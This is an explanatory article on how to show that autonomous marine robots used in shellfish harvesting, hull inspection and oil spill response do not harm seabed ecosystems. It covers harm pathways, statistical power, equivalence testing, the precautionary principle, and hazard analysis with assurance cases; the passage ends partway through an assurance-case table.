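# How to show that autonomous marine robots will not harm the environment

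## The robots, their work and the ways they can do harm

Marine robots are machines that work in or on the sea with no one aboard. Scientists, navies and oil companies have used them for decades, mostly for observation, such as mapping the seabed, sampling the water or filming pipelines. Newer robots also do work that involves contact, such as picking shellfish off the seabed, crawling along ships' hulls, and helping responders find and recover spilled oil. This work may well be good for the sea, as the robots' makers often say, but it puts a moving machine among living things, often in water too deep or murky for anyone to watch. Whether the machine does damage depends first on the type of robot, its job and what it replaces.

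### Types of robot and degrees of autonomy

A person steers a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), usually through a cable that carries power down and video up. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable and carries out its mission without a person steering. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat with no one aboard, controlled by a remote pilot or its own software. These vehicles vary widely in size, and so would the effects of a collision with one. *Future Marine Autonomous Systems* (Furlong and Bernardini, 2021) compares the one-metre ecoSUB, a very small AUV, with Boeing's 26-metre Echo Voyager.

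Some robots also combine features of different categories. IEEE's *Marine Robots* describes "hovering AUVs", which can hold still in the water like an ROV but have no cable. Marine Technology News' *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology* (2026) covers Clean Sea, a monitoring robot from the energy company Eni that can run under remote control or fully by itself. It also covers the V180, a 24-metre USV that carries an ROV and can lower it to 3,000 metres. Operators on shore can control both the USV and the ROV.

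Autonomy is likewise a matter of degree. At the lowest level, a pilot commands every movement. At the next, the robot holds its depth and position while the pilot chooses what to grip. With more autonomy, it follows a plan while a person watches, ready to stop it. At the highest level, the robot perceives, decides and acts with nobody watching. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, included this range in the code for autonomous ships that it adopted in May 2026. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), the code defines such a ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". A single robot can also have different levels of autonomy for different functions. For instance, it may steer itself between shellfish but wait for a person to approve each grab, and the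 grabbing matters more for marine life than the steering.

In *Inspection and maintenance of industrial infrastructure with autonomous underwater robots*, Nauert and Kampmann (2023) judged that autonomy was technically mature for surveys but still a research topic for work with tools. They found no autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) doing acoustic inspection, the usual way to measure the thickness of a steel wall. Marine Technology News reported in August 2026 that FlatFish, an AUV from the engineering company Saipem, had since measured wall thickness on fully autonomous missions during acceptance tests with the oil company Petrobras.

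### Three kinds of work

Seabed food production includes surveying, tending and harvesting the stock. In Chesapeake Bay, oyster farmers wash young oysters off the deck of a moving boat and then cannot tell precisely where they landed or how many survived. *New Technologies for Oyster Farming* (Pattillo, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes S3AM, a University of Maryland system that sends a tethered ROV and a small USV over the beds with cameras and sonar. Software turns the scans into a map of the oysters and plans a route for the harvest. A conventional dredge then harvests the oysters, so the robots' largest effect on the seabed, good or bad, comes through the dredge that follows their map.

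Robots are harvesting seafood around the Chinese port of Dalian. The Xinhua reporters 郭 and 张 (2026), in *中国水下机器人商业化应用提速 助力海洋牧场建设*, reported that three to five machines were on trial at marine ranches (areas of sea that companies stock and harvest) in Changhai County, with plans to expand to between 30 and 50. At a national contest in Dalian that September, one university team used a robot under shared human and robot control to collect eight scallops, six sea snails, two starfish and an oyster in half an hour. A month later 蒋 and 肖 (2026), in *“海上牧场”采捕有了水下智能“小帮手”*, wrote that a robot from Dalian Maritime University was already in commercial use at several ranches. It combines sonar and cameras to recognise sea cucumbers, urchins and shellfish in cloudy water. The two accounts are not entirely consistent, and both rest largely on what developers told reporters at a contest and a trade fair.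 Neither gives any figure for damage to the seabed or for animals taken by mistake.

Vessel inspection robots swim beside a hull or crawl along it. Marine Technology News' *Greensea IQ Launches Autonomous Hull and Infrastructure Inspection Robot* (2026) describes a recent example, Bayonet Sweep, which searches hulls for threats so that navies and port authorities need not send divers down. Greensea IQ developed it from EverClean, a hull maintenance platform. This link between inspection and cleaning is typical, because biofouling, the microbes, plants and animals that grow on submerged surfaces, hides a ship's metal. Nauert and Kampmann note that a general look at an underwater structure needs no cleaning, but a close inspection for corrosion or faulty welds requires removing all the growth. In-water cleaning, which removes biofouling while a ship is afloat, may or may not capture the debris.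 An "inspection" permit could therefore cover a robot that only carries a camera or one that scrapes the hull.

Oil spill response involves finding, tracking and recovering the oil. Nauert and Kampmann list tracking hydrocarbon plumes among the jobs that AUVs already do. In 2010, Sentry, an AUV of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, followed a plume from the Deepwater Horizon blowout more than a kilometre below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. At the surface, a USV can carry sensors into a slick that would expose a crew to fumes, tow a boom (a floating barrier) or operate a skimmer that lifts oil off the water. A spill robot can do harm without touching anything, because responders may leave a marsh unprotected if the robot's sensors miss oil.

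### Harm pathways

A harm pathway is a chain of cause and effect from a robot's action to damage to an organism or habitat. Two documents list many of these pathways. *Ethics of marine robots* (Larbey, Studley and colleagues, 2021) reviews the literature for Britain's National Oceanography Centre. In *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2025), the United States ocean agency NOAA assessed its own ships and uncrewed systems. Both deal mainly with research and survey work, so the table adds the pathways created by picking, scraping and skimming.

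| Harm pathway | How the damage comes about | Seabed food production | Vessel inspection and cleaning | Oil spill response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and crushing | Tracks, skids or grippers press on animals, plants or reef | Yes, above all in picking | Slight, unless the robot falls or strikes the harbour bed | In shallows and near shorelines |
| Stirred-up sediment | Thrusters and grippers raise mud, which clouds the water and settles on living things | Yes | In shallow berths | In shallow water |
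| Bycatch | The robot catches or kills animals that were not the target | Picking | Mobile animals sheltering in the growth | Skimmers and pumps |
| Noise | Thrusters, sonar, pumps and acoustic links disturb animals or mask their calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Light | Lamps attract, repel or disorient animals | Yes | Yes | Mostly at night |
| Tether entanglement | A cable or line snares an animal or wraps around a reef | ROVs | ROVs | ROVs and towed booms |
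| Carried organisms | Species or diseases travel on the robot to a new site | Between farms | Yes, above all in cleaning | Between spill sites |
| Released paint or debris | Brushes or jets free paint particles and live growth | Slight | Cleaning | Slight |
| Leaks | Fuel, hydraulic fluid or battery chemicals escape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost vehicles | The robot sinks or drifts away with its batteries and plastics | Yes | Yes | Yes |

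Some of these pathways are inherent in the robots' work, and no design can remove them entirely. Visual inspection, for example, needs light. Nauert and Kampmann cite a European standard that asks for at least 160 lux on a surface for general visual inspection and at least 500 lux, roughly the brightness of an office, for inspection from closer than 60 centimetres. A dimmer lamp would disturb animals less but make the inspection worse. Other pathways depend more on how people operate the robots than on the hardware. Larbey and colleagues point out that robots gather living films on their surfaces and then travel between distant waters, so they can carry invasive species. On oyster farms, where disease already kills much of the stock, a survey robot that visits several leases in one day could also spread disease between them, and rinsing it takes little effort.

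NOAA assessed how its own fleet's operations from 2025 to 2040 would affect the environment, considering seabed disturbance, clouded water, spills, sound, invasive species, entanglement and debris. It rated the effects on habitats and animals as adverse but minor, and as temporary or short-term. This is fair evidence about survey robots, but it applies poorly to robots that pick animals or scrape hulls, since NOAA's vessels do neither in the operations it assessed. The rating also relies partly on ships moving on, which a robot stationed at one site does not do. NOAA expects its high-frequency sounds to last from minutes to hours in any one place, and its low-frequency sounds from hours to a few days.

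Distance matters in the same way for lost vehicles. Scientists who run drifting ocean floats accept that most will sink, partly because the wrecks are scattered over whole oceans. That reason would not apply to fifty harvesting robots in one bay.

### What autonomy changes

An ROV pilot who sees a gripper close on the wrong animal can open it again. This is difficult without a cable, because radio waves that carry video travel only a very short distance through seawater before being absorbed. At the surface, as IEEE notes, radio travels freely and USVs can use satellite or mobile-phone links. Underwater robots usually use sound instead, which travels slowly and carries little data. Sound covers about 1,500 metres a second, so a robot three kilometres away receives a command after two seconds, and its reply takes two more. At ten kilobits a second, a respectable rate for an acoustic modem,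 a one-megabyte photograph takes over 13 minutes to arrive. In that time, a robot picking at the pace of the Dalian contest team would have taken seven more animals. Furlong and Bernardini describe an untethered vehicle that a pilot can steer over a faster through-water link, but such links are short. For most of an autonomous mission, a person can at best send a brief order such as "stop", and sometimes cannot send even that.

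The robot also cannot use satellite positioning while it is submerged. In *Comms and Control*, Laursen (2026) describes an ecoSUB AUV that launches itself from a station on the seabed and receives acoustic position updates from the station at ranges of up to 600 metres. Out of range, a robot must estimate its position from its own motion, and the error grows until the next fix. A large enough error could take the robot into a seagrass bed it has been instructed to avoid. More acoustic beacons would help, but they would add more sound to the water.

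This puts underwater robots at odds with the rule for autonomous ships. Under the IMO code, the people in charge should be able to understand what the system is doing and to "intervene or override" it, as quoted in Shipping Telegraph. A shore crew can do that for a USV over a satellite link, but an AUV out of acoustic range has to carry its own means of stopping.

Autonomy also changes the pattern of mistakes. Divers make different mistakes and can avoid those they see colleagues make, whereas robots with the same software share the same faults. If a recognition program mistook a protected animal for a scallop once in every hundred picks, one robot working an eight-hour day at the contest pace would take two or three protected animals, which an operator might put down to bad luck. Fifty robots would take about 136 a day, all for the same reason. Robots with quite different jobs can also share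 software. Bayonet Sweep, for example, runs on the same software as the rest of Greensea IQ's Bayonet robots, and several vehicles can work on a hull at once. One correction to shared software repairs the whole fleet, but someone has to notice the fault first, and fewer people are looking when robots work autonomously.

The last change is that robots may spend far more time at a site than ships do. Jean Crosetti, chief executive of the start-up Bubble Robotics, told Marine Technology News that vessels and crews make up 80 to 90 per cent of the cost of offshore inspection. The company wants robots that stay at sea all year, so that "what used to be episodic becomes continuous". If a ship used to visit a site for ten days a year, a resident robot that caused a tenth of the ship's daily disturbance would cause more than three and a half times as much over a full year. Biological evidence would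 be needed to tell whether a faint, constant presence affects animals more than a loud, rare one. But a claim of "less impact" should state whether it means per day, per tonne of shellfish or per year.

### What the robots replace

A robot that does some damage may still be an improvement, depending on what it replaces, and dredges are easy to improve on. The Chesapeake oyster dredge that Pattillo and colleagues describe hangs from one side of the boat, so the boat circles and drifts at random across the lease. The crew separates saleable oysters from shell and bycatch on deck. The routes S3AM plans would take the dredge towards dense beds and away from sensitive areas. Pattillo and colleagues write that this can reduce disturbance of the bottom, which is reasonable to expect from the geometry, but they report no measurements of it.

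Divers are a much stricter standard of comparison than dredging, because a diver picks one animal at a time, sees what it is and can leave the rest alone. The Dalian robots are replacing divers, so comparing them with dredging would make them look too good. The main reason to replace divers is that their work is dangerous, and a regulator might accept a little more environmental damage in return for their safety. That trade is legitimate, provided that somebody states it openly.

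For most surveys, marine robots are compared with large ships. Furlong and Bernardini calculated that the robots need far less energy to build and run than a crewed research ship, chiefly because they are much smaller. The IMO has already set the comparison for autonomous ships, which must reach the level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

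Sometimes a robot does work that nobody did before. 蒋 and 肖 list as an advantage that harvesting robots can work in bad weather, in murky water and at hours when divers cannot. Those limits on divers have given some protection to ground they could rarely reach. The extra harvest there should be compared with leaving the seabed undisturbed.

### Assurance, verification and validation

Engineers use the word "assurance" to mean justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Others must be able to check that confidence, so a maker's own conviction is not enough. Assurance draws on verification, which checks whether the robot was built to its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification is right.

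A harvesting robot's specification might require it to stay at least five metres from any mapped eelgrass. Engineers can verify this fairly simply by running the robot along the edge of a mapped bed many times, in different currents, and measuring how close it comes. Validation needs different people and evidence. A biologist would want to know whether mud stirred up by the thrusters drifts further than five metres, how old the map is, and whether the bare-looking ground beside the eelgrass shelters young fish.

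Validation is the harder task at sea. Larbey and colleagues observe that underwater robots have little awareness of their surroundings, and that many of the situations in which they could do harm, such as jamming in a fishing net or sinking onto a coral reef, are too specific to foresee. This makes it difficult to analyse the risks before launch. A specification cannot contain a rule for an event its writers did not foresee, so the robot in the example could obey its five-metre rule on every run and still smother the eelgrass in mud.

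## What "no harm" means and how much data it takes to show it

The claim that a robot "will not harm the ecosystem" is too vague to test. A biologist would first have to decide what to protect, which quantity to measure, how large a change counts as harm, and what area and period to study. Changing any one of these choices can turn a pass into a fail on the same data.

### Four choices behind the claim

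An experiment in Cardigan Bay, Wales, shows that the acceptable amount of dredging depends on what people want to protect. Lambert, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Defining thresholds of sustainable impact on benthic communities*, had commercial boats dredge 13 sites for scallops at different intensities, up to about six complete passes, and left four more sites undredged. Six passes changed the seabed community as a whole about as much as it changes naturally between March and September. But a soft coral called dead men's fingers had not recovered four months later, and protecting it would mean limiting dredging to one pass on gravel and two on sand.

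The choice of what to measure matters just as much. In October 2022 a prototype mining vehicle drove more than 80 kilometres across the floor of the Pacific, 4,280 metres down, to collect metal-rich nodules. Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity*, counted the small animals in the mud before and after. The machine is far heavier than a scallop-picking robot, so the size of its effect is a poor guide to theirs, but the same methods would work for both. Four hundred metres from the tracks, where stirred-up sediment had settled, neither the number of animals nor the number of species per sample had changed significantly. But a few species had become more dominant, which made the community less diverse, and counting animals alone would not have revealed this.

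How large a change counts as harm is a value judgement, though biology can inform it. Small losses matter more in a slow-growing plant than in worms that replace themselves within a season. *Error, Power, and Blind Sentinels*, a paper on seagrass monitoring, cites a proposal that monitoring programmes should be able to detect a true loss of 10 per cent. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fisheries, lets users of its seafloor advice adjust the threshold between a healthy seabed and a degraded one.

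The same loss can look large or trivial depending on the area over which it is measured. Suppose a harvesting robot kills 37 per cent of the animals in its tracks, as the mining vehicle did, and the tracks cover 5 per cent of a shellfish lease. The loss over the whole lease is then less than 2 per cent. Both figures are correct, and an operator who quotes one should quote the other.

### Three standards of harmlessness

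Whether a study detects an effect depends on the sampling as well as on the robot. A company that takes four samples will miss all but the most drastic damage, while one that takes four thousand will probably find something, because a measured effect is very rarely exactly zero (Halsey, 2025, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*). Many people probably take "harmless" to mean that a study looked for an effect and found none. This standard is attractive because nobody has to say how much damage is acceptable, but it rewards companies for taking fewer samples.

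An operator gains nothing by collecting too little data if it has to show that the effect lies below a limit set in advance. The limit might be a loss of no more than 10 per cent of the sea pens within 50 metres of the tracks after one year. Two people with the same data should then reach the same verdict, and extra sampling makes it easier to show that a safe robot is safe. However, the right limit is seldom obvious from ecology, so a regulator may choose one that is practical to test, which could be well above what the animals can tolerate.

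The remaining standard, less harm than the method replaced, is closest to the choice people face. If a community is going to harvest shellfish anyway, it needs to know which method does less damage. Pulse trawling is a well-studied example. Dutch boats fishing for sole replaced the heavy chains of their beam trawls with electrodes, whose pulses make the fish cramp so they cannot escape the net. *Mitigating seafloor disturbance of bottom trawl fisheries for North Sea sole* estimates that from 2009 to 2017 the trawled area shrank by 23 per cent and the impact on the biomass of seabed animals fell by 61 per cent.

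But a method that does less damage than a destructive one may still do a lot, and it may do damage of another kind. *Electrotrawling can improve the sustainability of the bottom trawl fishery for sole* (Rijnsdorp, Boute and colleagues, 2024) reports internal injuries in 40 per cent of the cod sampled from pulse trawls. Pulse boats also appeared on softer ground where other fishers had never seen a beam trawler, so the fair comparison there was with no trawling. Oil spill responders make this kind of comparison in a net environmental benefit analysis, which includes the damage expected if nobody responds.

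### Comparing worked and unworked sites

All three standards need an estimate of what the robot changed. This is difficult because seabed life rises and falls with or without machines. A before-after-control-impact study deals with the problem by counting animals at the worked site and at a similar unworked site, the control, both before and after the work. Suppose the worked site falls from 120 animals per square metre to 90, while the control falls from 110 to 100. The worked site lost 30 animals, but it would probably have lost 10 anyway, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20:

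(90 − 120) − (100 − 110) = −20

Simpler studies can overestimate or underestimate the robot's effect. Someone who watched only the worked site would blame the robot for all 30. Someone who compared the two sites only after the work would find a difference of just 10, because the worked site started with more animals.

The mining trial shows how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. At the test site, Stewart and colleagues found an average of 332 animals per square metre in November 2020, 249 in May 2021 and 168 in September 2022, all before the machine arrived. They think a change in the food supply most likely caused the decline. Two months after the test, the machine's tracks held 106. With 2020 as the baseline, the machine would seem to have removed 226 animals per square metre, but 164 of those had disappeared before the test.

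Between September and December 2022, the number of animals per square metre rose from 170 to 225 at one control site and from 215 to 234 at the other. Stewart and colleagues report a 37 per cent loss in the tracks, a fall of 62 animals per square metre, but they compare the tracks only with the same area before the test. The loss is 117 animals per square metre relative to the change at the first control and 81 relative to the change at the second, so the 37 per cent figure may be an underestimate. They found neither control's rise statistically significant, so the size of any underestimate is uncertain.

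The method assumes that the worked site and the control would have changed by the same amount without the robot. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable if several controls change by similar amounts over time. The controls have to be far enough from the worked site that the robot doesn't affect them. If the robot's sediment drifts over a control, it harms animals there too and hides part of the effect. If the robot frightens fish into the control, the same fish are counted as a loss at the worked site and a gain at the control, which exaggerates the effect.

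*Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems* cites simulations in which studies with only a before-and-after comparison, or only a control, got the direction of the effect right 70 per cent of the time and underestimated its size 55 per cent of the time. Studies with both got the direction right 100 per cent of the time. This full design is rare at sea. *Evidence for the effects of decommissioning man-made structures on marine ecosystems globally*, a survey of research on oil platforms, wind farms and similar structures, found it in about 3 per cent of the articles. About 28 per cent had no comparison of any kind.

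### How many samples it takes

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. With those conventions, a rule of thumb gives the number of samples needed in each of two groups:

n = 16s²/d²

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much samples vary, and d is the difference to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the conventional 80 per cent power.

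Marine animals live in patches, so a standard deviation of half the mean is plausible. Detecting a 20 per cent difference then takes 16 × 0.5² / 0.2², or 100 samples in each group. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many. A before-after-control-impact study needs more samples than a two-group comparison because its estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two. If all the samples are independent, each of the four sets has to be twice as large, which means 200 samples per set to detect a 20 per cent difference.

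| Change to detect | Samples in each group, simple comparison of two groups | Total samples, before and after at a worked site and a control |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 128 |
| 30% | 45 | 356 |
| 20% | 100 | 800 |
| 10% | 400 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 12,800 |

Few studies collect nearly as much data as the lower rows of the table require. Stewart and colleagues sorted 80 cores of mud containing 4,350 animals, and recommend at least five cores, ideally ten, per site on each visit. Their counts varied less than the table assumes, which reduces the data needed. The standard deviation was about 21 per cent of the mean at the test site just before the test, 32 per cent in the tracks afterwards and 40 per cent where the sediment had settled. If disturbance makes the seabed patchier, as ecologists often find, it also makes the damage harder to measure.

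Good design can make up for some of this. Lambert and colleagues write that most earlier dredging experiments could detect only changes of more than 50 per cent. By dredging 13 sites at a range of intensities, they had a good chance of detecting a 25 per cent decline per pass in every major group of animals living on the seabed surface, and 15 per cent in some. They accepted a 10 per cent risk of false alarms because they thought missing real damage in a protected area would be worse. The work took about 1,100 hours of commercial fishing.

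More samples do not always help, though. The formula assumes that each one adds independent information, and a hundred cores from one bay reveal little about how bays differ. *Incorporating uncertainty in Indigenous sea Country monitoring with Bayesian statistics* describes a programme that counts fish on video in the Kimberley, in north-western Australia. The programme had a better than 50 per cent chance of detecting a loss only once more than 10 per cent of the fish had gone. Using up to four times as many video stations at a site would not have improved that chance.

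### Testing for safety instead of harm

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. If the data are unsurprising, the test has failed to find harm, but it has not shown that the robots are safe. Halsey writes that around half of scientific papers wrongly report a non-significant result as "no effect".

A non-significant result may not rule out a large loss of animals, as the sediment-covered area in the mining trial shows. Stewart and colleagues found an average of 178 animals per square metre in five cores from that area, compared with 168 in ten cores taken before the test, and reported no evidence of a change in abundance. Their published averages and standard deviations give a 90 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of changes compatible with the data) from a loss of about 58 animals per square metre to a gain of about 78.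 The sediment could therefore have killed about a third of the animals or had no effect on their numbers. A company could easily shorten the paper's careful "no evidence of a change" to "no change".

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as a limit agreed in advance, and checks whether the data rule this out. Halsey's example compares the heart rate of red deer when walking and when rutting, and treats any difference below 10 beats a minute as too small to matter. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +10 and the other against −10. If both reject, the true difference is probably between these limits. At the usual 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the limits. In one version of the example, both tests reject and the researcher can conclude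 that any difference is negligible. In another, an ordinary test would find "no significant difference" and many researchers would stop there, but one of the two equivalence tests does not reject, so the researcher needs to collect more data.

If a regulator had limited the change in the sediment to 20 per cent, or about 34 animals per square metre, the mining company would not have passed, because the interval extends well beyond that limit in both directions. Gains count as well as losses because they can also indicate damage. In Cardigan Bay, some scavengers became two to four times as abundant where boats had dredged twice or more.

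If a robot has no effect, passing an equivalence test need not take many more samples than an ordinary study. With a standard deviation of half the mean and a limit of 20 per cent, about 107 samples in each group give an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the robot causes a 10 per cent loss, the same chance takes about 310 samples in each group, because the study has to distinguish a 10 per cent loss from a 20 per cent one. A robot that does less harm therefore needs fewer samples to pass. Everyone has to agree on the limit before seeing the data, or a company could choose one just beyond the edge of its own confidence interval.

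Regulators already use such tests on land. Under *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, field studies start from the assumption that the pesticide does harm, because earlier stages of testing have not ruled it out. *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, on genetically modified crops, notes that some people call the equivalence test a "proof of safety", and that it makes those who claim safety responsible for running a good enough experiment. A text from the National Academies Press sets a lower standard, which is that anyone offering proof of safety should state the study's power to detect an effect large enough to matter. Most small studies would have too little power to support a claim of safety.

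### Who should have to prove what

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the operator, and people disagree about whether it belongs there. Those who think it does usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before the science is certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 only forbids governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

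In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that the stronger version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. He thought people overlook this because they notice what a new technology might damage more readily than what they lose by going without it. In the case of marine robots, a regulator might hold back a careful harvesting machine for years while the dredge it would replace keeps operating.

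Something like this happened to pulse trawling. The European Union banned electric fishing in 1988 but allowed limited exceptions from 2006, and licences for the Dutch fleet eventually rose to 84. In 2019 the EU decided to restore the ban without waiting for the final results of a large Dutch research programme. ICES's *Pulse trawling advice released* (2020) then concluded that switching to pulse trawls had reduced the sole fishery's impact on the ecosystem. The ban still took full effect in 2021, and the boats went back to trawling with chains. When the Netherlands challenged the ban, the EU's Court of Justice answered that scientists recognised the advantages of pulse trawling but had not yet identified all the risks.

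The case supports Sunstein only in part. Rijnsdorp and colleagues, who favour the pulse trawl, also blame the way governments expanded the licences, which angered fishers who were losing catch to the new boats. There were scientific reasons for caution too. According to ICES's *Advice released on effects of pulse trawling* (2016), the gear could be more benign than beam trawling, but the rules were too weak to keep out harmful versions. ICES's *Request from France for updated advice on the ecosystem effects* advised against extending such gear to other fisheries without a full impact assessment. That is a good argument against rapid expansion, but a much weaker one for making existing boats return to a method that did more damage to the seabed.

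Another legal scholar, Noah Sachs, defends the strong principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He argues that it allows trade-offs and does not require removing all risk. A regulator could, for example, ask the proponent to prove that an activity's benefits outweigh its costs. American law already works this way for new medicines, which need approval before sale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that proponents have to meet a set threshold of proof, not absolute certainty. It also notes that a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" may tempt companies to avoid gathering data, since whatever they find can only hurt them.

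Sachs has the better argument about incentives. The operator controls the robot, knows where it has been and profits from it, so the operator can usually get the evidence most cheaply. But Sunstein is right that a test applied only to the newcomer protects existing methods. Regulators can address both points by basing the burden of proof on what the robot replaces. Where it would replace a dredge, the operator should show that it does less damage than the dredge, with both machines working comparable plots. Where it would harvest seabed that nobody harvests now, the operator should pass an equivalence test against undisturbed seabed.

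### Slow recovery and cumulative effects

Even a large and well-designed study can end too soon to measure recovery. Lambert and colleagues returned to Cardigan Bay after four months and found that most groups of animals had recovered. Dead men's fingers had not, and Ross coral, a brittle colony-forming animal, may need more than five years. Stewart and colleagues sampled two months after the mining test, which was enough time to count deaths but not to measure recovery. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* describes marks from a 1979 test that were still visible in 2023. Animals may have returned despite such marks, since some studies of old tracks have found normal numbers of them in the mud. Nobody could predict from two or four months of data whether they would return.

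Slow recovery matters more when a machine returns to the same place. In Cardigan Bay, each pass of the dredge left the biomass of dead men's fingers 27 per cent lower after four months. These losses multiply, so three passes would leave about 39 per cent of the original biomass. A harvesting robot might do far less damage per visit but as much over time. If it removed 5 per cent of a slow-growing species each year and none grew back, about 40 per cent would be gone after ten years. Detecting any single year's loss would take 1,600 samples in each group, so ten smaller annual studies could all find no significant effect. Five operators working the same bed, each within a limit of 10 per cent, could do as much damage in one year.

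Small trials also tend to make recovery look easy, because animals from the surrounding seabed can crawl or drift into a small worked patch. When a fleet works the whole ground, fewer animals are left nearby to move in. Lambert and colleagues used unusually large plots to reduce this problem, but still noted that animals could move in from the unfished ground around the plots.

The choice of baseline can also hide gradual losses. If each year's study compares its counts only with the previous year's, a species can disappear without any one study recording a large change. Biologists therefore need counts from before the first robot arrived. They also need control sites that stay unworked for as long as the robots operate, because animal numbers at the Pacific site halved in under two years with no machine there. A shellfish company would have to leave part of its ground unharvested for years.

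## Evidence from design: hazard analysis, assurance cases and proofs

Counting animals reveals damage only after a robot has started work. A regulator deciding whether to allow its first dive must rely on evidence from the design, such as an analysis of what could go wrong, tests of individual parts and mathematical proofs about the software. Engineers developed these methods for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear power stations, mostly to protect people and equipment. The methods can also protect eelgrass if engineers include damage to it in the analysis.

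### Listing hazards and tracing their causes

A common starting point is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe how it works. A team from several disciplines takes each function of a system in turn and asks how it could deviate from what the designers intended. Guide words such as "no", "too much", "too late" and "wrong value" keep the team from considering only the failures it already expects. For a robot that picks scallops, a few rows of the results might look like this:

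| Function | Guide word | Possible cause | Damage | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure height above the seabed | Wrong value | The sonar pulse passes through soft mud and bounces off firmer ground below | The robot sinks into the mud and crushes animals | A second height sensor of a different type |
| Recognise a scallop | Wrong value | Cloudy water | The gripper takes a protected animal | A second check before the gripper closes |
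| Push with the thrusters | Too much | The robot fights a strong current near the bottom | Mud settles on nearby animals | A maximum current in the operating limits |
| Receive a stop order | No | The robot is out of acoustic range | Damage continues until the mission ends | An automatic stop after a set time without contact |

The team needs a biologist, because an engineer might see a robot driving against a current as a battery problem and overlook the mud it stirs up.

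Engineers draw a fault tree for each serious outcome to show how failures combine, which a list of hazards does not show. The outcome goes at the top and its possible causes branch below. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, while an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. If the causes are independent and rare, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and very nearly add at an OR gate.

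Suppose the outcome is the death of an animal other than a scallop, and take some invented numbers. The recognition software mistakes another animal for a scallop in 1 pick in 100, the second check misses a tenth of these mistakes, and half of the animals die from the handling. The gripper can also crush a neighbour. Another animal lies within its reach in 1 pick in 20, and in 1 of every 50 such cases the gripper closes badly and kills it. The probability of a death per pick is then

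(0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.02) = 0.0015

or 1.5 deaths per 1,000 picks. Fifty robots working at the pace of the Dalian contest would make about 13,600 picks in an eight-hour day, so even this low rate would kill about 20 animals a day.

The multiplication is valid only if the two checks fail independently. If both use the same camera and fail together in cloudy water, the second check adds nothing, and the rate rises to 6 deaths per 1,000 picks. Such shared causes of failure are easy to miss because each part may look reliable when engineers test it alone.

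Engineers can also work down the tree from a limit to a requirement for each part, which gives tests such as those of the recognition software a definite figure to meet. If the limit is 2 deaths per 1,000 picks and crushed neighbours account for 1 of them, the recognition software can be wrong in at most 1 pick in 50 when the second check works as intended, or 1 in 500 without that check.

### Choosing the limit

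Analysts cannot derive the limit at the top of the tree from the tree itself. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use to set such limits for risks to people. In Britain, operators often have to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which depends on the cost and effort of reducing it further. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American regulators apply a similar test to new medical devices. Another principle compares the added risk with the natural death rate in the group least likely to die.

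These principles apply fairly well to the seabed. The French one would compare the robot with the divers or dredges it replaces. The one based on natural deaths would give a long-lived soft coral more protection than a worm that dies within the year. "As low as reasonably practicable" is useful alongside a fixed limit, because it would require an operator to fit a cheap second camera even if the robot already met the limit.

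Dong and colleagues favour a target for an AUV that inspects structures based on the average performance of human divers or ROV pilots. They warn that few records of that performance exist and urge the industry to start collecting them. Likewise, before a regulator could require harvesting robots to match divers on bycatch, someone would have to count the divers' bycatch.

### An assurance case for a shellfish-picking robot

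An assurance case brings the hazards, limits and test results together in one argument. Its authors start with a claim about the whole system and divide that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. They also state the conditions and assumptions under which the claims hold. The case is usually a diagram, so a reader can follow any branch from the top claim to a particular test report. British nuclear regulation requires such cases.

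For the scallop robot, the top claim might be: "On this lease, with visibility of at least 2 metres and a current below 0.5 metres a second, the robot kills fewer than 2 non-target animals per 1,000 picks, and less than 1 millimetre of stirred-up mud settles in a season anywhere more than 5 metres from its path." The figures are again invented, but a real claim would need figures of this kind. The branches below it would each need different evidence:

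| Supporting claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Meeting the two limits protects the animals people care about | Counts from before the robot arrives, and experiments on how much burial the local animals survive |
| The hazard list has no serious gaps | The HAZOP records, and a review by biologists and divers who took no part in it |
| The software mistakes another animal for a scallop in fewer than 1 pick in 50 | Recognition tests on images from the lease, including the worst visibility allowed |
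| The second check catches 9 in 10 of those mistakes | Tests in which cloudy water or dirt has already misled the main camera |
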